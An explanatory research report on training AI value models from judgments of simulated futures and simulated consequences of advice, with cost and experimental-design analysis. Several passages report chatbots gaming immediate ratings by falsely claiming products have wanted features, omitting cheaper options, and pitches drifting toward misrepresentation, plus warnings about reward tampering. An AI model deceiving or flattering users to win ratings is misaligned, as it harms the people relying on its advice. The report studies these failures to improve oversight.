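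When the researchers changed the colours of both the road and the grass, the agent's performance dropped sharply, most likely because the value model had learned to score grey highly and green poorly.

Judges who see simulated futures can also reward impossible ones. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which an error in the world model lets an agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. If judges are asked which trajectory is better, they may choose the shortcut, which would teach the value model to favour an impossible route. Asking which trajectory is more realistic avoids this, because judges will reject the shortcut. *RENEW* uses these answers to correct the world model, with the same Bradley-Terry formula but with log p(τ) in place of V(τ).

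With randomly chosen queries, training a world model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match what it could learn from 1,000 recorded steps. On mazes ten squares wide, 1,600 comparisons concentrated where several world models disagreed raised the accuracy of a partly trained model from 87.6% to 97.2%, while uniformly chosen queries raised it to 93.2%. A program answered the queries in all these tests. The approach depends on people's intuition that walls are solid, and nobody has a comparable intuition about whether the equal income in future A would survive a recession.

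In *PRIMT* (2025), AI models both synthesise the trajectories and supply the preferences between them. One of its techniques, which could also be useful with human judges, is to make a small edit to a preferred trajectory, check that the edited version is worse, and treat the edited steps as the reason for the preference. For the city, the edit could be to change only whether people can leave the simulated worlds.

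*WorldReward* (2026) uses judgments of whether a generated video follows the camera commands and looks right, but not of whether the events in it are good. These judgments come mainly from two commercial AI models, with some human correction. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes an agent that improves using only simulated experience, but its value model learns from rewards already recorded in a dataset. World models have improved a lot since ReQueST, but these projects don't use them to ask people what outcomes they want.

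### From an arena to a society

In the apple arena, contractors judged clips that each covered less than a second of play. The city's next forty years last about 1.5 billion times as long. ReQueST labels one step at a time, so if each step were a year, a judge could mark down the year in which machines took over paid work, but not a loss of skill or trust too gradual to show in any single year.

More importantly, the researchers already knew the right answers. Contractors were instructed to draw 2.5 for a distant apple, 10 for a very close one and −10 near the edge, so they were estimating distances and didn't have to decide whether falling off was bad. Reddy's simulated judges also applied a fixed rule. This design is sensible because known answers let researchers check what the value model has learned. But the experiments only test whether a value model can learn an objective that somebody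 has already chosen. They don't test whether people can form a stable view of future C, or whether a model trained on those views would represent them.

Danger was also easy to recognise in the arena. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can spot unsafe states or the approach to them, and they warn that future AI systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise. Reddy and colleagues see a similar limit in long-term decisions, such as running a public transit system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments, where a judge may not be able to evaluate the agent's behaviour meaningfully. They suggest combining ReQueST with methods such as recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants on simpler tasks and then use them to help evaluate harder ones.

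## Showing judges the simulated consequences of AI advice

Contractors in the apple arena could see when the agent was close to an edge, but advice is harder to judge on sight because its value depends on what happens when people follow it. A customer who asks a chatbot which television to buy finds out whether the answer was good when the television arrives, but the rating that trains the chatbot usually comes at the end of the chat. *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), suggests simulating the outcome and showing it to the judge before asking for a rating. ReQueST also showed judges simulated events, but those were the agent's own behaviour, whereas RLHS simulates what happens to a person who takes the AI's advice.

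### Foresight and hindsight

A judge who rates advice straight after the conversation has to guess how it will turn out. Liang and colleagues call the result the foresight value:

foresight value = sum over s of b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as one in which the television has 8K resolution. z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and b(s | z) is the probability the customer then assigns to s. EU(s, z) is how well things would go for the customer, on average, if s were true and they acted on z. The chatbot's answer shapes z, so the chatbot can get a better rating by making the customer more hopeful, even if the outcome doesn't improve.

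The hindsight value replaces the customer's beliefs with the predictions of a world model:

hindsight value = sum over s of P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

The world model's own information is w. Developers can keep the conversation out of w, for example by leaving the chat out of the prompt when the world model is a language model. The conversation then no longer affects how likely the television is to be 8K, but z remains in the formula because the conversation still affects what the customer does.

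Suppose the listing for the cheapest television doesn't give its resolution. The customer values an 8K set at 1, any other set at −1, and leaving without one at 0. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the customer leaves and the rating is 0. If it claims that the set is 8K, the customer is 90% sure that this is true and buys the set, so the rating straight after the chat is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training on such ratings teaches the chatbot to claim that the set is 8K.

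With hindsight, a simulator determines what the customer finds in the box. If it gives a 30% chance of 8K, the purchase is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the false claim scores below the honest answer. Even if the simulator were quite wrong and the true chance were 45%, the honest answer would still score higher. Making the false claim sound more confident doesn't raise its score, because the conversation isn't an input to the simulator.

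Some errors in the simulator can still do harm. If the simulator put the chance of 8K at 60%, the purchase would be worth 0.2 on average, and a false claim would again be rewarded because it gets the customer to buy. Hindsight stops the chatbot from gaining by raising hopes, but the chatbot can still gain by steering people towards whatever the simulator overrates.

The incentive to raise hopes is strong in practice. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) examined chatbots from the RLHS project that had trained on immediate ratings. Before that training, one of them claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 20.9% of cases where it had no information about the feature, and in 11.8% of cases where it had information that the feature was missing. After the training, the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. The chatbot's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same products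 suggested that it hadn't become much more confused about the facts but had mostly stopped reporting them.

### Televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the customer had three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. In training, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, with instructions to insist on one feature. The simulated customer talked to the chatbot, bought something or left, and compared the service of two shops. The same model simulated the outcomes. Each task used 10,000 such comparisons to train chatbots of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

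Because the researchers knew every feature, they could also calculate a true utility for each decision. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the item lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

On the shopping task, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged a satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility fell to −0.71. The RLHS version had lower satisfaction, 0.41, but higher true utility, 0.18. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, true utility was still 0.12, which supports the claim that a mediocre simulator is good enough for this task.

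The customers in most of these tests learned only about the item they had bought, so a chatbot could still deceive them by leaving out better options. In one example, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer wanted, at $950 and $770. The RLHS chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and the simulated outcome showed only that its racks were adjustable. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the judge full information about the outcome, including the other options. For the city, a judge would likewise need to see what would have happened under the rejected laws.

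They then recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person had one shopping scenario with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked either an RLHF or an RLHS chatbot questions from a set list. They decided whether to buy, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether any item they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and a return counted as regret.

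| | RLHF chatbot | RLHS chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row alone gives a developer no reason to prefer either chatbot, but the other three all strongly favour RLHS. The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide bad advice. It doesn't show that people's ratings of simulated outcomes make good training data, because a language model produced all the training ratings and the outcomes shown to participants were the products' true features.

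To justify using a language model as the judge, Liang and colleagues compared it with 30 people on each of ten scenarios. In all ten, it picked the shop that most people preferred. Ten scenarios is a small sample. A judge that agreed with the majority on only 75% of scenarios would still match it on all ten about 6% of the time. Predicting individuals is also harder than predicting a majority. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model simulating individual buyers' responses was right 61.6% of the time, which the thesis considers too low to reliably replace human evaluation.

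Nobody seems to have independently replicated the human study, but newer work gives reason to be careful about the simulator. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes an agent doing tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based set of household chores, with a language model simulating the household. The agent completed 97% of the tasks in this simulation, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real ALFWorld, only 3% succeeded. The simulator had generated events that couldn't happen and then stayed consistent with them, so a judge would have had no obvious sign of the error. With a simulator that reconstructed the household's rules, the agent completed 88% of the tasks in simulation and 85% on replay. In the shop, the simulator only had to determine whether an item had a certain feature, while a forty-year simulation of a city would have many more chances to go wrong.

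### Following advice through a society

Advice to a city council affects people who took no part in the conversation, unlike advice about buying a television, which mainly affects the buyer. Denton and colleagues argue that anyone aligning AI with long-term welfare has to say whose welfare counts, over what period and by which values.

In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to account for those other people. Their system starts with a question and a draft answer. A language model lists events that could follow if somebody acted on the answer, then events that could follow from those, and so on. It labels each event with a likelihood, a severity and a time scale of days, months or years. The search stops at a set depth or when all the new events are unlikely. The number of events grows quickly, since four consequences per event would produce 1,364 events over five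 levels.

The system keeps the events that rank highest for likelihood and severity and identifies the groups each one would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities. The language model then describes each group's likely concerns, and the chatbot rewrites its answer to take them into account. Training treats the rewritten answers as the preferred ones, so that the chatbot learns to give better answers without running the simulation each time.

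Sun and colleagues say the simulator doesn't need to share human values, because it only predicts what happens next. But the same model also writes the feedback on behalf of the affected groups, and that feedback depends heavily on the model's assumptions about what people care about. If the model were asked how retired factory workers would feel about the equal income in future A, it would probably draw on what such workers have said about layoffs, because nobody has lived in future A.

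To test whether the system could spot indirect harm, the researchers built a set of 100 questions that look innocent but could lead to harm if someone acted on the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial language model, generated the questions, and people checked them. The system outperformed other methods of identifying the harmful ones by more than 20%. However, the annotators read a language model's description of the possible consequences before choosing their labels, so the set may over-represent harms that language models can already predict.

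They also compared answers to 100 questions from each of three existing safety tests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The new system's answers won 92% of comparisons on AdvBench, 76% on SafeRLHF and 54% on WildGuardMix against answers produced by several language models debating each other. AdvBench consists of openly harmful requests, which a chatbot can refuse without looking years ahead. The system did worst on WildGuardMix, where long stories can disguise the harmful request.

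One case study resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal. An engineer asks for help writing software that detects an emissions test and temporarily changes how the engine runs. The chatbot's first draft gives instructions, but after the system predicts investigations and public outrage, the chatbot advises against the idea. The researchers removed names and dates to keep the model from recalling the scandal, but its training data surely covered emissions cheating, so the case is weak evidence that the model can predict the outcome of a new situation.

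Of the mistakes reviewed in the simulated chains, 71.6% were causal, meaning one event didn't plausibly lead to the next. Even accurate predictions didn't always improve the advice. In one case, a user planning to rob a convenience store asked how long his cousin should wait in the car. The system correctly predicted the harm to the neighbourhood, but the rewritten answer still recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

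Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't properly model how uncertain each step is. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. For each action an AI might take in a negotiation or similar situation, the model predicts several possible responses, with a probability and an outcome value for each. Keeping several futures instead of one improved results in all five test environments. But the model learns from repeated simulations, so it doesn't provide new information about what people value.

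### Whether judges can recognise a good outcome

Participants in the television study could easily judge the outcome because their instructions, like those of the contractors in the apple arena, told them what to want, and they could check whether the set had 8K. But if a simulation predicted that an automation law would lead to future C, a judge would still need foresight to imagine living there, and the description of future C can make the judge too hopeful, as the chatbot's promises did. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, avoid asking for such judgments on the grounds that people and language models assess societal consequences inconsistently.

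Liang and colleagues prove that a judge who sees a long enough simulation makes choices close to those of someone who could see the whole future. They add up rewards over time and count later ones for less, so their proof already excludes the judge who hates switching between machine work and human work. They also calculate the largest possible error. If each year is worth between 0 and 1 and counts 1% less than the year before, two futures could differ by as much as 100 points in total, and a forty-year simulation could get that difference wrong by up to 66.

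One possible answer is to ask the people who would live with the outcome, as RLHS does with its buyers. For the city, this would mean simulating residents of 2080 and asking them. But residents may like the simulated world they grew up in because they have never known anything else. The RLHS formulas treat a person's preferences as fixed, but advice that changes what the rater wants can win approval that way, even when the simulator isn't given the conversation.

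Something like this may already happen with chatbots. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in separate data from users who left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more than the usual share of thumbs-ups. Some users who had sent messages written by the chatbot later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", so hindsight would have corrected their ratings. Others came to believe conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, and acted on those beliefs. While they still believe the theories, they may well look back on their actions with approval. Denton and colleagues cite a similar finding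 that flattering AI answers about conflicts made people feel less responsible and less willing to repair the relationship, so someone could lose a friend this way and still think the advice was good.

*Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, recommends asking willing users days or weeks later how things turned out. Their answers would be used first to evaluate models and then, if the measures prove valid, to train them. Developers could also compare these answers with judges' ratings of simulated outcomes for the same advice, to find out how often the simulation or the judge was wrong. They can do this for advice about televisions or quarrels with friends, but not yet for future C, which nobody has experienced.

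## Generating detailed futures and what it costs

Nobody has lived in future C, so someone or something has to invent the version that judges see. Reddy and colleagues' generator only had to move a dot or a car, but a generator for the city has to produce forty years of events. A language model can write these events as a story, a society of simulated agents can act them out, and a world model can render them as a place that a judge can view or walk through.

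### What each generator produces

A language model can turn a premise into a written history of the future. For future C, the premise might be a paragraph about cheap headsets and shrinking working hours, and the history would include dates, laws and characters. The model can also rewrite that history with one change, such as a law that guarantees the right to leave. The text is easy to read and edit, but it contains only what the model happened to write.

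In a society of simulated agents, a program tells a language model where each character is, what she remembers and who is nearby. The model returns what she does next, and the program updates the world. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) describes an early example in which Park and colleagues filled a game world resembling *The Sims* with such characters and got believable individual and social behaviour. For the city, developers could impose an automation law on some simulated residents and let events unfold without deciding the outcome in advance. The output is a log of everything that every resident did, which is too long for any judge to read, so a further step has to turn it into a description.

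Commercial world models now generate video that responds to the user's movements. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 is one of the most capable publicly available models at the end of 2026. Google announced it in October and opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. A user describes a scene, gets a photorealistic version with sound, and can explore it, talk to the characters and type in changes while it runs.

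The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that a Genie 4 scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. But Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), citing Google's model page, puts continuous use at about one minute. For longer visits, Google's *Genie 4 is now available* recommends the older Genie 3, which now runs for up to three minutes and can link several worlds. Runway's competing GWM Worlds 2 also responds to its user and generates sound.

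Google charges for Genie 4 by subscription, not by the minute. Only early-access partners are due to get it through the Gemini API, so a team that wanted thousands of sessions would have no public price to budget from.

Half an hour in future C would take ten Genie 3 sessions, and the city could change between sessions. A judge could also see that a street was clean, but not who received the equal income or what people had given up for it. Google has demonstrated a partial solution in robotics, where a language model splits a task into steps and passes them to Genie 4 as text while the simulation runs. A language model could likewise write the city's forty-year history, and a world model could show a few moments from it.

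### How people have judged machine-written futures

Barnett and colleagues' 2024 study comes closest to the procedure in this report. They tested whether people would expect a transparency law to reduce the harm that generative AI does through the news media. They started from 50 kinds of harm that earlier researchers had drawn from stories written by people. For each one, GPT-4 wrote three short stories set in the United States in 2029. It then rewrote every story as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers transparency, were in force. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harm, and 39 of the 50 kinds passed, which left 117 pairs of stories.

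Each of 234 people recruited online read three pairs of stories, so six people rated every pair, and half of them saw the version with the law first. They scored each story from 1 to 5. Without the law, the average severity was 3.66, and the law lowered it by 0.38. The score for how many people the harm would affect fell from 3.79 by 0.23. Plausibility, at 3.94, hardly changed.

The effect varied a lot between stories. In one, a reader called Mary can't get out of a partisan echo chamber of AI-written news. In the rewritten version, labels on the AI-written articles lead her to question them and look for human-written ones. Severity fell from 4.67 to 2.67. Severity rose slightly in stories about media fatigue, perhaps because labels give tired readers one more thing to process.

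These drops depend on GPT-4's guess about the law's effects as well as on the raters' values. GPT-4 wrote that Mary noticed the labels. In another story, it wrote that all news consumers pay attention to the fact-checking of a fabricated scandal, which is optimistic. If it had written that people ignored the labels, the drops would presumably have been small, even with the same law and the same raters. The raters judged how bad each story was and weren't asked whether the law would lead to it.

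A successor study, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), used people's ratings to build a larger search. It took measures that members of the public had proposed against three of the harms. The 31 measures for political manipulation alone allow more than 2 billion combinations. A search algorithm tried combinations, a language model rewrote the stories for each one, and a language model given a different prompt scored the results in place of people.

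The researchers needed human ratings to tune and test that scoring, but people disagreed widely. On 234 stories with six or seven raters each, the average agreement between raters was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then had 109 people rate 18 stories on the three harms under study, with about 36 ratings per story. They found no consistent differences between demographic groups, so the disagreement was mostly between individuals.

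Raters who know the setting can judge plausibility as well as severity. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) had workers rate 450 machine-written accounts of how AI agents could cause trouble in their own jobs. The accounts averaged 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.70 for usefulness, but only 2.96 for originality. Someone who has done a job for years can tell whether a story about it makes sense, but nobody has that kind of experience with future C.

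### Faults in the generators, and how to measure them

Generators tend to repeat the same few futures. Before settling on the 50 specific harms, Barnett and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten stories on each of ten broad themes. For well-being, nine of the ten stories involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. When they later asked explicitly for physical harm, GPT-4 wrote about anxiety and paranoia. All of its stories about social cohesion were to some degree about polarisation, whichever kind of harm the prompt named.

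Developers can measure the variety of the futures by sorting them into types and computing 1 / (sum of p²), where p is each type's share of the total. If 900 of 1,000 futures end in comfortable idleness and 100 in mass unemployment, the result is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. The developers would have paid judges to read 1,000 futures with only as much variety as 1.2 equally common types. Naming the wanted types in the prompt helps, as it did for most of the 50 harms. But the measure can't detect a type that is missing from the list. If the list omits simulated worlds, the measure won't show that the generator never wrote future C.

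Drift is a loss of consistency as a future gets longer. In Genie 4, the position and appearance of objects can change after long exploration or many edits, according to Mynavi News. Written futures can drift too, for example when a character retires in 2051 but is at work in 2060. If each simulated year has a 1% chance of introducing a contradiction, about a third of forty-year histories will contain at least one.

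This is probably the easiest fault to measure. Testers can leave a street in a simulated world, come back and compare the two views. For text, they can extract the facts from each decade and count the contradictions. But a low count shows only that the future is consistent. The household simulation in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* produced impossible events and then remained consistent with them.

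Generators also carry over assumptions from their training, and these are harder to find because the resulting story can be coherent. In Barnett and colleagues' 2026 study, the researchers acted as the expert panel and marked some proposed measures as legally or technically infeasible. One was for social media companies to label AI-generated posts, which the panel thought nobody could yet do reliably. When the search did not use the panel's ratings, 67% of the final policies included at least one infeasible measure. The language model had written futures in which the measures worked. The study's plausibility check removed fewer than 0.1% of the combinations.

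Some omissions probably come from safety training. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 could not produce a usable story about discrimination, and Barnett and colleagues suspect that content moderation was the cause. Simulated societies can also misrepresent particular groups. Research reviewed in the 2026 study finds that language models reproduce averages better than the behaviour of such groups, especially marginalised ones, which they may caricature.

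Developers can measure part of this by giving several generators the same premise and checking where their futures diverge. But models trained on much the same text may share a mistake, and comparing them won't expose it. Developers can also compare a generator's simulation of a present-day population with surveys, or test a single assumption directly, such as whether readers change their behaviour when they see a label.

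*From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) distinguishes prediction, which suits systems with one likely outcome, from foresight, which explores a range of distinct outcomes. Developers can have a generator forecast next year and score the forecast a year later. They can't check its distant futures against the facts, and two models with the same record over one year could still write very different versions of 2080. If a council never passes an automation law, nothing will ever confirm or refute the future in which it did.

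The usual substitute is to ask judges how plausible a future seems. In the 2024 study, the stories with and without the law both scored about 3.9 for plausibility. They describe the same events turning out differently, so a developer could not use these scores to judge whether the law would work. Reading about the future can also change what people find likely. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested letters about climate change. People who got a letter from a person in the future rated a desirable future 0.42 points less likely than the comparison group did, and a letter from a child lowered the rating by 0.30. Ratings of an undesirable future barely changed. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that plausibility ratings partly reflect the text people have just read.

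### What a thousand futures cost

The cost of collecting judgments is roughly

total = F + n·g + n·k·h·w

Generating and judging n futures costs F + n(g + khw), where F is the fixed cost of the generator, g is the cost of producing each future, k is the number of judges per future, h is the number of hours each judge spends on a future, and w is the hourly wage. With 1,000 futures, 10 judges per future, half an hour per judgment and an assumed wage of $20, judging costs 1,000 × 10 × 0.5 × 20 = $100,000. If each judge spends five hours immersed in each future, judging costs $1,000,000.

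Short stories are much cheaper. In the 2024 study, each rater took about 14 minutes to read and score six stories and earned $3.25, and the raters cost about $760 in total. A two-minute story may be enough to judge news labels, but it leaves out nearly everything about life in a city over forty years.

The setup cost, F, varies a great deal. With a commercial language model, it mainly covers writing prompts and checking the results. Training a world model from scratch also requires data, which Rahtz and colleagues' contractors spent 160 hours collecting for one small arena.

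For a future that takes half an hour to read, about 7,000 words, g would be $280 if a person wrote it at 500 words an hour for $20 an hour. Shorter pieces cost less. In *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software*, Stadler, Katins and colleagues (2025) paid 60 people $14 an hour to write scenarios about using software. Each scenario took 30 to 34 minutes, so it cost $7 or $8.

Providers charge for language models by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word, so a 7,000-word future is about 10,000 tokens. TrustList's *Google opens Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers at $2 and $10* reports that the model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Both prices double after 30 November 2026. At the higher price, writing one future costs $0.20, or $2 if planning and discarded drafts bring the total to ten times as many tokens.

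A simulated society needs far more text. Suppose 100 residents each make one decision a month for forty years, which is 48,000 decisions. If the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 for each, a decision costs 1.2 cents and one future costs $576. A hundred residents is a very small city, and one decision a month leaves out most of what people do. A cheaper model would reduce the cost, but simulating a thousand residents would make it ten times higher.

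The table shows these estimates for 1,000 futures with ten judges each, leaving out F.

| Generator and description | Generation | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| People write 7,000 words | $280,000 | $100,000 |
| Language model writes 7,000 words | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 simulated residents, then a summary | about $576,000 | $100,000 |
| Interactive world, five hours per judge | 50,000 hours of simulation | $1,000,000 |

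When a language model writes the text, almost all of the cost is now human judging. Halving the cost of generating the text would save $1,000 out of $102,000, while halving the reading time would save $50,000.

The formula changes for interactive worlds because each judge who walks through a simulated city takes a different route, so the world model has to generate each visit separately, whereas ten judges can read the same page. Generation then costs n·k·h·r, where r is the price of an hour of simulation. If r were $20, the same as the hourly wage, the five-hour study would cost $2,000,000 instead of $1,000,000. At three minutes per session, the study would also need a million Genie 3 sessions.

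Ten judges per future may not be enough. If the agreement of 0.07 in Barnett and colleagues' data is treated as the correlation between two raters' scores, a standard formula (Spearman-Brown) gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

reliability = 0.07k / (1 + 0.07(k − 1))

With ten judges, the reliability of the average rating is 0.43, where 1 means that a second group of ten would rank the futures the same way. Reaching 0.8 would take about 53 judges and raise the judging cost to $530,000. These estimates are probably too pessimistic for the city, because all of Barnett and colleagues' stories were about harm, and similar stories are harder to rank than very different ones. A value model also pools evidence from many futures, so it doesn't need a precise average for each. Developers may do better with two judges for each of 5,000 futures, which costs the same in judging as ten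 judges for each of 1,000 and only $8,000 more in generation.

### Language models as substitute judges

Since wages make up most of the cost, developers could save money by having a language model do the judging too. A judgment that involves reading 10,000 tokens and writing 500 costs about 5 cents at the higher Gemini price, so 10,000 judgments would cost about $500 instead of $100,000. Asking one model ten times is not the same as asking ten people, but developers can give the model a different persona each time.

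Barnett and colleagues' search would hardly have been possible with human raters. In each round for political manipulation, their algorithm tried about 200 policy combinations and rewrote three stories for each. Paying six people to rate every story would have cost about $1,800 per round at the study's rates. With a language model, a complete run of many rounds cost $60 to $180, though it took a couple of days.

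On the 18 test stories, the model's scores correlated with people's at 0.794 for severity, 0.707 for the number of people affected and 0.616 for plausibility. These results are better than they look, because each human average comes from about 36 noisy ratings, and even a perfect predictor might reach only about 0.86. But the test is small, and if the correlation is between averages for each story, the range consistent with 0.794 is about 0.5 to 0.9.

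Substitute judges also have consistent biases. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, a language model rated the machine-written risk accounts higher than workers did for plausibility (4.81 against 4.03) and lower for originality (1.80 against 2.96). The model rated all 8,356 accounts and the workers only 450, so the comparison is not exact, but the gaps are large. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave scientific conclusions phrased as general statements higher credibility ratings than laypeople did, by 1.05 and 0.69 points, and also higher impact ratings.

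A constant bias cancels out in a comparison, so it does no harm. Barnett and colleagues checked this by having two of Anthropic's Claude models score the same stories. The Claude models gave consistently lower scores than the original model, o3-mini, but the drops in severity and reach after a policy did not differ significantly. A bias that affects only some futures would not cancel. If a model overrated every future with headsets in it, the value model would learn to favour headsets.

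Real and simulated judges can also agree and both be wrong. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained a small language model to write product pitches that would appeal to 20 simulated customers. The simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitches to the original's about 56% of the time, and so did real people, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In a social media version of the experiment, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for a different model, though it fell for another. Neither the real nor the simulated judges could check the claims they read, and a judge reading about future C can't either.

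An AI model standing in for a person has more to do in an interactive world, because it must decide where to go and interpret what happens. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine AI models try out actions in a simulator before acting in games and robot tasks. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were right. Most of the models still did worse on average with it than without it, apart from the GPT-5 family. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model understands a simulated city because it can move around in one.

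The most serious problem with the saving is that a substitute judge is itself a value model, extrapolating from people's past judgments to whatever the generator writes. Barnett and colleagues' model matched people on stories about American news a few years ahead, which resemble much existing commentary. Nobody has tested whether such a model matches people on future C, where the developers wanted new information. If they train on its answers there, they are filling the gap in their data with another model's guess. Barnett and colleagues themselves oppose using language models to simulate public opinion without underlying human data.

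Developers can still save money by combining model scores with human judgments. They could have a language model score all 1,000 futures for $500 and pay people to judge a random 100 of them for $10,000. If the model's errors on those 100 look the same for every type of future, developers can correct its other scores. If the errors are concentrated in one type, such as futures without paid work, they can spend the next $10,000 on human judgments of those futures.

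## Choosing which futures to ask about

The simplest way to choose comparisons is to pair the generated futures at random. Suppose there are 1,000 futures, and in ten of them people live in simulated worlds that they can't leave. Only about 2% of random pairs will contain exactly one of those ten. If a judge takes an hour to compare two futures and earns $20 an hour, then 1,000 random comparisons cost $20,000, and only about $400 of that pays for evidence about how judges value being able to leave.

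The developers could have the generator produce more locked worlds and include one in half of the comparisons, which would give them 25 times as much evidence about the lock for the same money. But first they need to know which differences they have too little evidence about. That depends on coverage, which is how fully the judged futures span the ways in which possible futures differ. Developers can calculate coverage for a simple value model.

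### The design matrix

Suppose that developers describe each future by a list of numbers x, one for each feature, and use a linear value model:

V = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each weight is the value of one unit of a feature. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two futures' scores, w·z, where z = x_A − x_B lists how the futures differ on each feature. If they match on a feature, its weight doesn't affect the difference, so the judge's answer gives no information about that weight.

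The design matrix adds up these differences:

M = sum over all comparisons of z zᵀ

The outer product z zᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is zᵢ times zⱼ. For any direction u, meaning a mix of features scaled to length 1, uᵀMu is the sum of (z·u)² over all comparisons, which measures how much the compared futures differed along u in total. The eigenvalues of M are these totals for a particular set of perpendicular directions, which includes the best-covered and worst-covered directions.

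If an eigenvalue is zero, the two futures in each comparison did not differ along its eigenvector u. Developers could then add any multiple of u to the weights without changing any prediction on the training data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses this fact in a proof, where adding a suitable multiple of u reverses the prediction for some pair that nobody has judged.

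The working households from the city example show how this happens. Each household has two features, its total income and the part it earns by its own work. Every household in the data lives on its earnings, so comparing an income of 5 units with one of 3 gives z = (2, 2). After 10,000 such comparisons, the eigenvalues are 80,000 and 0. The direction with eigenvalue 0 is (1, −1), which represents income without work. Future A, with 8 units and none earned, differs from future B, with 4 units all earned, by (4, −4), which lies entirely in the direction without data.

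A near-zero eigenvalue is almost as bad. Adding ten comparisons in which a household with some inherited income has one unit more in total and one unit less in earnings than its neighbour makes the eigenvalues 80,000 and 20. If judges split evenly on those ten, the estimated score gap between A and B is zero, with a standard error of about 2.5. A range of two standard errors either side runs from a 1% to a 99% chance that a judge picks A. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 would take about 1,000 comparisons of this kind, but only 64 direct comparisons of A with B if judges split evenly on those too, because A and B differ four times as much as the two neighbours do. This is a good argument for showing people hypothetical futures.

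The information from comparing two futures depends on how predictable the judge's choice is, as well as on the size of the difference between them. For a difference of a given size, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the judge picks future A. This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.02 when 98% of judges would agree, so the second comparison adds about a thirteenth as much information. Random sampling produces many comparisons with predictable answers.

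### Twenty features, 512 futures

Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 futures, but a value model could score them all with 210 weights. With yes coded as +1 and no as −1, the model could have 20 main effects, one for each feature, and 190 pairwise interactions, one for each product of two features. An interaction lets the value of one feature depend on another, as when people like an equal income only if machines do the work. Each comparison can constrain the weights along at most one direction, so developers need at least 210 comparisons to estimate them all, and more because judges are inconsistent.

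Market researchers use conjoint analysis to find out, for example, how buyers trade a laptop's weight against its price. They show people imaginary laptops and choose the combinations of features with a fractional factorial design, which covers a small, balanced fraction of all the possibilities. Here is such a design for three features of the city, using four of the eight possible futures.

| Future | Machines do the paid work | Equal income | Simulated worlds |
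|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Any two columns contain each combination of yes and no exactly once, so no feature's effect is mixed up with another's. But the last column is yes exactly when the other two match. If judges prefer futures 1 and 4, they may like simulated worlds, or they may like an equal income when machines do the work and dislike it when people do. Statisticians call this aliasing, and judgments of these four futures can't show which explanation is right.

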